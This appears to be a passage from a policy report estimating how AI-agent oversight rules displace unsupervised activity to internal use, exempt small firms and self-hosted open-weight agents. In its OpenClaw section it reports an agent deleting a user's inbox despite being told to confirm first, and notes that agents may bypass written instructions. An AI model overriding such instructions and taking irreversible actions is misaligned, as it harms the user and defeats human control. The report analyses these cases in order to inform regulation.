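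Microsoft sells an approved alternative and BlackFog sells software that prevents data leaks, so both benefit from a high number. The questions also differed, and Microsoft's 71% includes anyone who tried a chatbot even once. All three figures depend on what people were willing to admit, so they may be too low.

None of the surveys measured what happened after an employer imposed a restriction. An older survey, published by the software company Software AG in 2024, came closer. It asked office workers about a hypothetical ban, and 46% said they would keep using their own tools. But saying this carries less risk than defying a real ban. A difference-in-differences study comparing firms that introduced approvals with firms that didn't would be better evidence.

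The surveys also cover AI tools in general, and most of that use is probably people pasting text into a chatbot. An agent that pays invoices needs access to the company's bank account, which most employees don't have. Employees can more easily use agents unnoticed for deletions and small contracts. For instance, a sales assistant could let a personal agent accept a supplier's standard terms by email.

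Under the example rule, all of this would be a breach rather than displacement, because the rule still binds the employer. But the same unsupervised actions would continue. An analyst who treats the company's official agent log as complete would conclude that they had stopped, and would overstate the rule's effect.

### Signs an outsider could look for

The most obvious sign of a move into internal use is a longer gap between a model's first internal use and its release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. Developers also used more recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, internally before release. If a new law applied only to released models and the typical gap then grew from three months to nine, developers might be using the extra time to run agents that the law doesn't cover, or they might be doing longer safety tests. The gap exists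 only for models that are eventually released, so if a developer kept its best model internal permanently, that model would not affect the average.

| Sign | What it could reveal | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| Longer gap before release | More internal use of new models | Whether rules or safety tests caused the delay |
| Outside tests that come after wide internal use | Staff relied on a model before anyone independent had checked it | Whether the company would have tested earlier under another rule |
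| Results that no public model could produce | A stronger internal model exists | How many actions it takes, or who supervises them |
| California's incident reports | Serious failures, possibly including some from internal use | Ordinary use, and which company was involved |
| Reports by outside assessors | How well internal monitoring works | Why the company kept the model internal |
| Companies cancel purchased agents and rent more raw model access | Firms are building their own agents | Whether they dropped the approval step or just wanted a lower price |

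Some of this evidence already exists. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One said that tests, including those for scheming and cyberattacks, had come first, while another said they had come afterwards. Mills mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. The proof is good evidence that the company was using a powerful model internally, but it doesn't show why customers didn't have it.

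Better evidence may come soon. California must publish anonymous, combined figures on critical safety incidents every year from January 2027, and developers' reports will have to state whether internal use was involved. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and monitoring from the inside, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If those assessors published how many actions internal agents take each month and how many a person reviews, outsiders could begin to estimate leakage into internal use. Without those two numbers, a forecaster can show that internal use is growing but not that a rule caused the growth.

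## Checking for moves to small firms and unregulated sectors

If a rule exempts small firms or covers only one sector, agent work can move within the same country to an exempt firm, or to a sector that offers a similar service under lighter rules. For instance, a bank's customer might switch to a payment app. The example rule as worded has neither gap, but lawmakers often exempt small firms, as three American states do in their laws on advanced AI.

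### What three states count as a large developer

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share two thresholds (AGORA; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). They define a frontier developer as a company that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

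| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the safety framework and audit |
| Duties on every frontier developer | Basic transparency report, incident reports | The same | The same |
| Main extra duties on large ones | Safety framework, risk summaries | Also a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Also a disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly independent audit |

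These laws apply to companies that build models, not businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers, a distinction MultiState (2025) draws for SB 53. None of them requires a person to approve an agent's actions. A retailer that uses an AI purchasing agent has no duties under these laws, whatever its size, so they give it no reason to hand the work to a smaller firm.

The computing threshold is far above what an ordinary software company uses. An H100 chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second and might average 40% of that in training, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

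10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that is roughly $140 million. A start-up with $1 billion from investors and no sales could afford it and still not count as a large developer under the amended law. New York's original law would have covered that start-up, because it defined large developers as those spending over $5 million on one model and over $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law would require only the basic report and incident reports from the start-up, and the main penalty clause mentions only large developers.

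Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year, a developer that grows from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 counts as large only from January 2028. Few developers are likely to hold back sales to avoid that status. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer would lose far more than that by turning customers away. Splitting the company wouldn't keep it below the revenue threshold, since the revenue of affiliates under common control counts towards the total.

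### How to measure bunching

When a rule applies only to firms of a certain size or larger, some firms stay just below the threshold. Economists call the resulting cluster bunching. To measure it, they count the firms of each size, fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, and compare the curve with the actual counts near the threshold.

Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 firms with 45 to 49 employees and 800 with 50 to 54, but the register lists 1,250 and 560. That is 250 more firms than expected below the threshold and 240 fewer above it, which suggests that about 240 firms deliberately stayed below it.

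The method assumes that the numbers would have followed the curve without the rule. Researchers can test this with data from before the rule began. They also have to check what else changes at the same firm size, because bunching can't show which duty the firms were avoiding if there are several.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm with 50 employees has had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and meet several other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these duties cost. Its main results cover manufacturing.

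They found a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees and a shortage of firms with 50 to about 58. Firms were also more likely to stay at 49 employees than at 47. About 12% had exactly 49 employees two years running, compared with 4% for 47.

There were also roughly 9% fewer large firms at each size than the pattern among small firms predicted. If a 1% rise in labour costs makes a firm about 5% smaller, as the researchers assumed, this shortage implies that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on wages. Other assumptions about how strongly firms respond gave estimates from 0.7% to 5.9%.

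In their model, the duties also shift work to exempt firms. Large firms hire less, which lowers wages, so small firms hire more. If wages can fall freely, small firms gain nearly 200,000 jobs and total employment hardly changes, so the leakage rate for jobs is close to 100%. If wages can fall only part of the way, as the researchers think is realistic for France, about 140,000 jobs disappear. The model is a poor guide to agents because displaced payments have no equivalent to workers looking for other jobs.

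The spike may be mostly false reporting. When *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, the spike disappeared. Payroll records are much harder to falsify because they list every employee. At the threshold, the share of firms under-reporting their workforce jumped from about 50% to 70%. Firms with 50 workers tended to leave out one, firms with 51 tended to leave out two, and so on, which is hard to explain as careless counting.

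Under-reporting their workforce let firms avoid the duties. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared workforce passed 49, but barely changed when the real workforce did. Firms that under-reported also grew about as fast as the others, so they were not limiting their growth to stay under the threshold.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that cheating explained much, because France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees, and because investment per worker rose near the threshold, as if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. But under-reporting could produce the same rise, since a firm that reports 49 of its 52 workers appears to invest 6% more per worker. The payroll evidence is more convincing about the spike. The 2.3% estimate is harder to judge. Garicano and colleagues got similar results from payroll data,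 because the estimate depends mainly on the shortage of larger firms. But the estimate also assumes that firms above the threshold obey the law, and many did not.

### American companies just under $75 million

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, requires listed companies with a public float of at least $75 million to have an outside auditor check their internal controls. Public float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold.

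Dharmapala (2022), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected float figures from company filings for 1993 to 2015 and found no detectable bunching below $75 million before the Act, which makes it unlikely that companies gathered there for some other reason. A separate study, which the Cato Institute summarises, found significant bunching at the $25 million, $75 million and $700 million thresholds for disclosure and audit rules.

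*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) examined how companies stayed under the exemption threshold between 2003 and 2008. Some invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, which made the business smaller. Some reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, which lowers the float without changing what the company does. They also published more bad news, which could hold down the share price. All of these responses can be legal, unlike reporting a false headcount, but only the first clearly reduces real activity.

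Banks also bunch just below regulatory thresholds. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra rules on American banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and more again above $50 billion. The economists Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao estimated the cost of those rules from the number of banks that stayed just below the thresholds. They found that the cost was substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. A government could check companies' estimates of the cost of an AI oversight rule in the same way, if the rule has a size threshold and there are some years of data.

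### Work that moves without any bunching

An exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees could let agents escape supervision in several ways, but bunching reveals only those that involve firms near the threshold. If a company with 2,000 employees loses business to a rival with 12, neither is near 50, so the distribution of firm sizes shows nothing unusual there.

| What happens | Does it show up as bunching? | Is it leakage? |
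|---|---|---|
| A 52-person firm cuts its staff to 49 and keeps its agent | Yes | Yes, for the payments the agent still makes |
| A 52-person firm reports 49 staff | Only in the declared figures | No: it is a breach, though the payments continue |
| A large firm loses customers to a 12-person rival | No | Yes, if the rival's agent is unsupervised |
| A large firm hires a 12-person supplier to run its agent | No | Yes, if the rule binds the supplier instead of the customer |

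American debit cards show how much business can pass through small, exempt suppliers. Since 2011, a federal rule has capped the fee that a bank with more than $10 billion in assets can collect from a shop when a customer pays by debit card. Smaller banks can collect more. Chime, a financial app with more than eight million active customers in 2025, earns most of its revenue from card fees. It is not a bank, and two banks below the threshold hold its customers' accounts, so the higher fees apply to the customers' purchases.

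The exemption helps explain why Chime's partner banks are small, but it is not the only reason for Chime's success. Customers also liked its free accounts, and an app without a banking licence needs a partner bank anyway. Lawmakers meant the exemption to protect local banks, but it also benefited an app with customers across the country.

### Similar services under different rules

A difference in rules between sectors matters only if customers can switch from one sector to the other. The EU's AI Act treats software that prices life and health insurance for individuals as high-risk but leaves out car insurance. No business will move because of that, since a car policy can't replace a health policy. Borrowers can switch between types of lender more easily, but the Act regulates credit scoring by use, so a lending app that scores applicants has the same oversight duties as a bank.

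Payments in the United States are a better place to look. In November 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule that let it inspect payment apps with more than 50 million transactions a year, much as it inspects large banks. Congress repealed the rule in May 2025. The month before, PayPal, which was not an American bank, had released tools that connect AI agents to its payment services. If a bank offered the same service, federal examiners would ask how it controlled the agents. A payment app still needs state licences and must follow federal law on unauthorised transfers, but it faces less federal inspection.

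The repeal is a weak test of whether agents move. The rule had been in force for only four months, and payment apps had been growing for years. American bank regulators also don't require a person to approve each payment an agent makes, so a customer who switches from a bank to an app doesn't avoid an approval requirement. A future rule that applied only to banks would create a difference between the two. Mortgage lending moved to nonbanks after 2008 partly because the new burdens fell mainly on banks.

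To trace such a move, an analyst would need to follow the same customers before and after the rule. Bank records alone would be misleading. Suppose a customer approves one €500 transfer from a bank account to an app, and an agent then makes 40 purchases from the app's balance without supervision. The bank's records would show one supervised payment and none of the purchases.

The EU has something close to an approval rule for payments, and it doesn't have this gap between sectors because licensed payment apps have the same duty as banks. Since 2019, EU payment law has required customers to confirm most electronic payments with two proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. There are exceptions, including one for online payments under €30, so an agent could avoid some confirmations by making small purchases. But that exception stops applying after a few payments in a row or a modest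 total.

### The example rule with a 50-employee exemption

Suppose lawmakers exempt firms with fewer than 50 employees from the example rule. Before the rule, agents make 100 units of unsupervised payments, 80 at large firms and 20 at small ones. The rule doesn't apply to the 20 units at small firms, which are a gap in coverage but not leakage, because the rule didn't cause them.

The large firms then start approving 50 of their 80 units, stop making 10, and hand 20 to small suppliers that run agents for them. If the rule applies to whoever operates the agent, those 20 units are now exempt.

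Leakage rate = 20 ÷ 80 = 25%

Unsupervised payments fall from 100 units to 40. If the rule applies to the firm whose money the agent spends, the 20 units still need approval. The exemption's effect therefore depends on which firm's employees are counted, and lawmakers could easily leave that unclear.

A large firm could save money by using such a supplier. On the earlier assumptions, approvals for 10,000 payments a month cost the firm €120,000 a year. If a 12-person supplier charges €50,000 a year to run the agent without approvals, the firm saves €70,000 a year. With 100 such customers, the supplier would make a million unsupervised payments a month and take in €5 million a year, while still counting as a small firm.

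In manufacturing, a headcount threshold limits how much work can move, because 49 people can produce only a limited amount. Firms with more than 58 employees still made about 72% of the output in the French data. Software has no such limit, and a firm may have few employees because agents do its work. I therefore expect more leakage from a headcount exemption for agents than from the French one.

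Large firms have reasons to hesitate, however. They would have to give a small company access to their bank accounts, and that company might be unable to compensate them for a serious mistake. A listed American company must also maintain controls over its financial reporting even when a supplier handles its payments, and its auditor may ask for evidence of those controls. These checks are likely to slow the move most at the biggest firms. A company with 80 employees and no outside auditor could make the move more easily.

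The clearest sign of this kind of displacement would be a rapid rise in the payments exempt suppliers receive per employee, with most of the growth coming from customers above the threshold. A regulator could find this in the suppliers' invoices. Counting small firms would not reveal it, because one supplier can serve a hundred large customers.

### Why lawmakers exempt small firms anyway

In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislature supports close attention to the most advanced models while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also warns that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. French unions and officials could not easily verify who was covered,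 which is partly why under-reporting worked there.

The case for exempting small firms is strongest when a duty costs about the same for every firm. Setting up a quality management system, for example, would be a minor expense for a large company but could ruin a four-person start-up. An exemption also makes enforcement easier. About 99% of EU businesses have fewer than 50 employees, and together they employ roughly half of the people who work in business. Inspectors could therefore check only the remaining 1% or so of firms and still cover the employers of the other half.

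This argument is weaker for the example rule, because the time spent on approvals rises with the number of payments. A small shop whose agent makes 20 payments a day would need someone to spend about half an hour a day approving them. That is annoying, especially for an owner who works alone and wanted the agent to order stock overnight, but it is unlikely to close the business. An exemption based on headcount would also cover a supplier with equally few staff that makes a million payments a month and could do far more harm.

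## Checking for moves to self-hosted open-weight agents

An exempt supplier is still a company, and an inspector can ask for its invoices. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer may have no supplier at all, so a regulator is less likely to find that agent than an agent in any other destination. The size of this difference depends on which parts of the agent the person actually controls.

### The parts of an agent

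An agent consists of a model, the software that turns the model's output into actions, a machine to run that software, and the accounts it can use. Suppose a user of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, sends it a WhatsApp message asking it to pay the plumber. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a gateway receives the message and matches it to earlier conversations. A runtime then adds the stored history and sends everything to the model. The model returns a request to use a tool, in this case the web browser, and the runtime carries it out. The browser opens the bank's website, where the user is already logged in.

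An approval step belongs between the model's request and the tool. A supplier that runs the software can put the step there and stop customers from removing it, but users who run the software themselves decide whether to have one.

That is true whichever model the agent calls, so self-hosting and open weights are separate matters. OpenClaw typically relies on an outside model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, according to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by IMDA, the Singaporean authority behind the country's voluntary framework for agents. With self-hosting, a supplier no longer controls the approval step. Using open weights can also remove the model supplier, which would otherwise see the agent's requests and could close the user's account.

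| Arrangement | Who controls the approval step | Companies a regulator can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier runs the agent and the model | The supplier | The supplier, banks and platforms |
| The user runs OpenClaw with Claude or GPT | The user | The model supplier, banks and platforms |
| The user runs OpenClaw with an open-weight model on a host's servers | The user | The host, banks and platforms |
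| The user runs OpenClaw and the model at home | The user | Banks and platforms |

These companies see different parts of what an agent does. A model supplier can see a request to make a payment, but not whether a person approved it. A host that rents out a bare server may know only how much computing the customer used. The foundation that now publishes OpenClaw can change future versions but not the copies people already have.

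The example rule binds the user, so an unsupervised payment by a self-hosted agent breaches it. If the law instead puts the duty on suppliers, or exempts personal use as the AI Act does, the same payment counts as displacement. The harm is the same either way, so a forecaster should estimate both breaches and displacement.

### How many people run OpenClaw

By May 2026, six months after its release, OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub and was the site's sixth most-starred project, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). A star is a kind of bookmark, so the count measures interest rather than use.

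The other widely repeated figure is at least 220,000 exposed installations, which Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear* attributes to the security company SecurityScorecard. Its researchers scanned the internet for OpenClaw's control panel, the web page where a user manages the agent. They recognised the panel by its icon and by names in security certificates. The panel should open only on the user's own machine, but a wrong setting can expose it to everyone.

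The number rose quickly. On 9 February 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries. *The headline is about infrastructure, not autonomy*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, lists later counts of 42,900 addresses in SecurityScorecard's published research, more than 135,000 installations in a news report, and then over 220,000 on the company's live dashboard. Some of that increase may come from counting installations instead of addresses, since one address can host several installations. By late March the reported figure was about 500,000, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents.

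The scan misses every properly configured installation. It also includes some that people probably tried once and forgot, since about 78% of the panels in an early scan still carried one of the project's two previous names. None of these figures shows how many agents paid for anything.

### Whether a rule caused the growth

No oversight rule preceded OpenClaw's growth. The AI Act's oversight duties had not yet taken effect, and Singapore's voluntary framework came out two months after OpenClaw did. Chinese regulators began looking for ways to add protections after OpenClaw had spread widely, according to a New York Times story cited by Gizmodo. The control panels were in dozens of countries with very different laws, which suggests a common cause, such as the product itself.

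IMDA attributes OpenClaw's popularity to its ease of use. OpenClaw works through chat apps people already have, can reach local files, remembers earlier tasks and accepts add-ons called skills. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* also credits convenience and low setup cost.

Privacy is a weaker explanation than it seems, because an agent on a home computer that calls Claude or GPT may still automatically send the user's messages, files and emails to the model's supplier. Users avoid this only if they also run the model themselves.

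Some users may have installed OpenClaw to avoid approval steps that suppliers had added by choice. According to Gizmodo, most AI agents won't complete a purchase without a person's approval. If such steps led people to install OpenClaw, a law requiring them would give more people the same reason to do so. A survey asking new users what they had used before, and why they left it, would help settle this.

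### Harm from a self-hosted agent

OpenClaw's security record is a reason to set *d*, the relative harm of a displaced unit, above one. By late April 2026, a public database listed over 400 OpenClaw-related vulnerabilities, including more than 100 rated high-severity and more than ten rated critical. Security researchers had found over 800 malicious skills in OpenClaw's public marketplace by mid-February. By default, the software keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so an owner may not be able to find out why a payment went wrong.

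IMDA's case study, published on 14 May, tells individuals not to use the open-source version for financial transactions. It repeats the framework's advice that a person should approve payments and deletions. It recommends enforcing that approval through system controls, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction.

Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting Yue's email inbox anyway. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Someone who self-hosts an agent may therefore sincerely try to comply with an oversight rule and still fail, with no supplier to fix the problem.

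If leakage is one third and an approval step prevents half the harm, a displaced payment has to be twice as harmful as before to cancel the rule's benefit. That is easy to believe for a badly configured OpenClaw agent, but a list of vulnerabilities doesn't measure losses per payment. OpenClaw's developers had also released more than 100 updates by the end of April, and Nvidia offers a more secure version.

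### American companies and Chinese models

Companies can run open-weight models too, usually on rented servers. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of the committees' seven-month joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor.

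Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its flagship model on one from Moonshot. This became public only when an outside developer identified the Moonshot model.

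The chairmen found that companies adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American systems. They also found that American developers offered no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the ranking the chairmen used. Amazon released a stronger one, Ergo, on 1 December. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had given a similar reason in an interview, calling Qwen "fast and cheap".

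None of these reasons is avoiding human oversight. This is only modest evidence, because the chairmen were investigating dependence on China and no American law would have required the companies to approve their agents' actions. Three companies are also a small sample, and nobody would need to approve a summary of a support call.

The findings are more useful for judging how fast companies could move. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. A company that can drop an open-weight model that fast can probably also adopt one quickly if a rule makes its commercial agent slower to use.

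Such a move would be hard to detect from outside the company. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contracts with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so no invoices record their use of the models. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, but one download can serve a single hobbyist or a company with thousands of agents. A regulator can still ask the company. The committees wrote to all three companies, and each supplied documents and briefings. A rule that binds users is therefore still enforceable against a firm that runs its own model, while a rule that binds only suppliers may not be.

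### How the capability gap limits displacement

Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day a public closed model reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

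Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI put the average at four months for January to May 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported that the lag in cyberattack and defence skills was six to seven months in October. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions, which suggests that public tests understate the lag.

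The gap affects a user's decision because the weaker model does lower-quality work. The lone developer in the earlier example saved €1,440 in the first year by switching, after allowing €500 for the weaker model's mistakes. The switch would lose money only if those mistakes cost more than €1,940, almost four times the allowance.

The gap between open and closed models hardly matters for simple work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the longest task they complete in half of their attempts, with length measured as the time a skilled person would need. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months.

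Ratio of task lengths = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can. That difference could determine which agent a firm chooses for a two-day contract negotiation. But Mozilla concludes that either kind of model is adequate for tasks under eight hours, so the difference probably doesn't matter for paying an invoice, which takes a person a few minutes.

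A constant gap also keeps only the newest kinds of work from moving to open models. Suppose the example rule starts on 1 January 2028 and open models are four months behind. On that day they can already do whatever closed agents could do on 1 September 2027. The gap delays displacement of a given task by only four months, while passing a law takes years. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more hopeful, arguing that a six-month lead would give aligned closed systems time to warn people of a danger and prepare for it. That argument is about attempts by AI to take power, where six months may be useful, but a lead of that length is less helpful to a legislature.

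As the gap narrows, users lose less quality by moving, but they still need hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Compressed to half a byte each, the parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 18 chips, which would cost about $315,000 a year at $2 an hour each. A large company can afford that, but a lone developer would instead pay a host for each request, and the host is a company that a regulator can find. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day.

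A model that fits on a good desktop computer is further behind the best closed models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which needs about 60 gigabytes at the same compression, scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, against 158 for GPT-5.5. That difference is about twice the average gap between the best open and closed models. gpt-oss-120b dates from August 2025, so newer small models may do better. Still, for an agent with no host or model supplier, the relevant lag is that of the small model, which is longer than the headline figure.

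The gap could also widen if China released fewer models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect Beijing to allow the free release of basic models, review the most capable ones before release, and keep the most sensitive ones in China. Without Chinese releases, the best open-weight model on Raschka's measure would have been about six months behind in December instead of three. People could still keep using the models they had already downloaded.

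### Whether a regulator can still enforce a rule

People who think open weights make oversight rules unenforceable start from that last fact. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall a released model, that users can bypass its safeguards, and that current governance is not equipped for the resulting risks. The House chairmen say that stripping the safeguards from one leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that safeguards trained into a model offer little or no defence once its weights are public.

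These arguments are mostly about misuse, such as getting a model to help with a cyberattack. An oversight rule doesn't displace criminals, because they would not have asked anyone for approval anyway. But the point about control is even stronger for approval steps than for trained safeguards. A user has to retrain or trick a model to stop it refusing, but can simply leave an approval step out of self-hosted software.

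However, a self-hosted agent can do little of consequence without outside services such as banks, airlines or hotels. Some companies have begun to set conditions. United Airlines plans to block customers from using AI agents because of cyber threats, The Record reported in November 2026. World, a company that verifies people by scanning their eyes, has launched a tool to show that a real person is behind an agent's purchase. Meta made users of Moltbook, its social network for agents, solely responsible for what their agents do there. Payments seem to have been a small part of what agents did, at least in 2025, when checkout and payment made up 3% of their shopping-related activity, according to Human Security figures cited by Gizmodo.

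The weakness of this second view is that a bank can see a payment without knowing who made it, because an agent that uses its owner's login looks like its owner. The bank can ask for a code sent by text message, but SecurityScorecard found exposed agents that had access to people's texts as well as their credit cards. Such an agent might be able to enter the code itself, though supplying a fingerprint would be much harder.

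Which view is right depends on the action. For payments, the second view is more convincing, because banks already have to identify their customers and can refuse a transaction. However, cryptocurrency sent from a wallet on the user's own machine doesn't need a bank. The answer is less clear for contracts, since the other party may not know or care that an agent agreed to the terms. For deletions on the owner's own computer, the first view is correct, and extra duties on hosts and payment firms would not help.

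### What displacement would look like

A jump in downloads or hosting after a rule takes effect would be a reason to suspect displacement only if it was larger in the country the rule covers than elsewhere. Use can also grow quickly for other reasons. OpenClaw's exposed installations, for example, multiplied within weeks in early 2026 without any rule to explain it.

Suppose the example rule starts in March, and the number of exposed OpenClaw panels in the covered country rises from 1,000 to 1,900 by June. In similar countries without the rule, the number rises 50%, from 5,000 to 7,500. At that rate, the covered country would probably have reached 1,500 without the rule, so the rule may have caused 400 of its 900 new panels.

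The kinds of skills people install would also help identify the cause. If people in the covered country suddenly installed many more skills that make payments, but no more that manage calendars, the rule would be a likely cause. If both rose in the week that Moonshot released a better model, the model would be the more likely cause. If the rule moved activity to self-hosted agents, payments through commercial agents in the covered country should also fall at about the same time. Without that fall, the new installations probably reflect additional use.

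Location data can mislead, as it could have during Italy's ChatGPT block, because a developer who rents a server abroad is counted in another country. A company can also download a model once and copy it to every office, and the copies aren't counted. If an update closed the control panel by default, the number of exposed installations would fall everywhere even if use was still growing. Hosts' billing records would be more reliable than scans, and also show how much each customer uses a model. But they leave out anyone who runs the model at home, so an analyst who relied on them would miss the agents that a regulator has the least power to reach.

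## Measuring displacement once a rule is in force

No single record covers every place an unsupervised agent can go, so a government that wants to know a rule's leakage rate has to plan the measurement before it announces the rule. For the example rule, there are five steps:

1. Fix the unit of activity, such as the number of payments per month that agents make without a person's approval.
2. Record that number for at least a year before the announcement.
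3. Find a comparison group that follows the same market trends but can't take over any displaced payments.
4. Count the same unit in each likely destination.
5. Check whether something else, such as a new model or a price cut, explains the changes.

The unit of measurement should follow the wording of the rule. An agent that pays while its owner watches and could step in counts as unsupervised under the example rule, but a similar arrangement might satisfy the AI Act. Recording the value of the payments also helps, because a firm could approve its ten largest by hand and send thousands of small ones abroad.

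### Choosing the comparison group

The obvious comparison is between firms the rule covers and firms it leaves out. Suppose agents in each group make 100 units of unsupervised payments. The rule then lowers the covered group's total to 80 and raises the uncovered group's total to 105, and nothing else changes. A simple difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the uncovered group's change from the covered group's change.

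Simple estimate = (80 − 100) − (105 − 100) = −25

True change in the total = −20 + 5 = −15

Leakage rate = 5 ÷ 20 = 25%

The simple estimate counts the five displaced units twice, just as a comparison of American and European token sales would double-count any sales that moved between them. As a result, a rule looks more effective the more activity it displaces. The estimate of −25 is also compatible with any leakage rate from zero to 100%.

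| Change at covered firms | Change at uncovered firms | Simple estimate | Change in the total | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −25 | 0 | −25 | −25 | 0% |
| −20 | +5 | −25 | −15 | 25% |
| −12.5 | +12.5 | −25 | 0 | 100% |

Economists have run into this problem when studying regional policy. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) discusses two studies of American Empowerment Zones, which gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. One study compared the zones with neighbourhoods that had applied unsuccessfully, most of them far away, and found a significant fall in poverty. The other compared the zones with neighbourhoods within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect. Both results make sense if the zones also reduced poverty nearby, because the second study would have subtracted that reduction from its estimate.

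The remedy is to add a third group that the rule doesn't affect at all. If that group's payments stay at 100, comparing the other two groups with it gives a change of −20 for the covered firms and +5 for the uncovered firms. Dividing the uncovered firms' increase by the covered firms' decrease gives the leakage rate, which here is 25%.

De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi (2026), in *Three's a crowd*, used a design like this to study a special economic zone in Campania, in southern Italy. The zone gave tax credits to firms in certain export industries. The comparison group was firms in a similar part of Sicily with no such zone. Employment rose by about 6.8% at the eligible firms and by 3.8% at firms in Campania's other industries. If the study had used those other Campania firms as the comparison group, it would have estimated the effect on eligible firms at only about 3%.

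For the example rule, dental practices in a distant country could serve as the third group. A dentist in Ohio may use an agent to pay suppliers, but will never take over a Lyon manufacturer's payments. An outsourcing firm in Tunis might take them over, so it belongs among the destinations. The companies that supply the dentists' agents should also have no customers in the covered country. Otherwise, a company that switched on approval for all its customers would change the third group too, much as websites outside the GDPR briefly cut their trackers.

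Sometimes no such group exists. *Doubly robust estimation of direct and spillover effects using multiple pre-treatment periods* (2026) proposes methods that can instead use data from several periods before the policy. These methods would suit a mature market such as bank lending better than the market for AI agents, where last year's trend doesn't reliably predict this year's.

### Moves made before the start date

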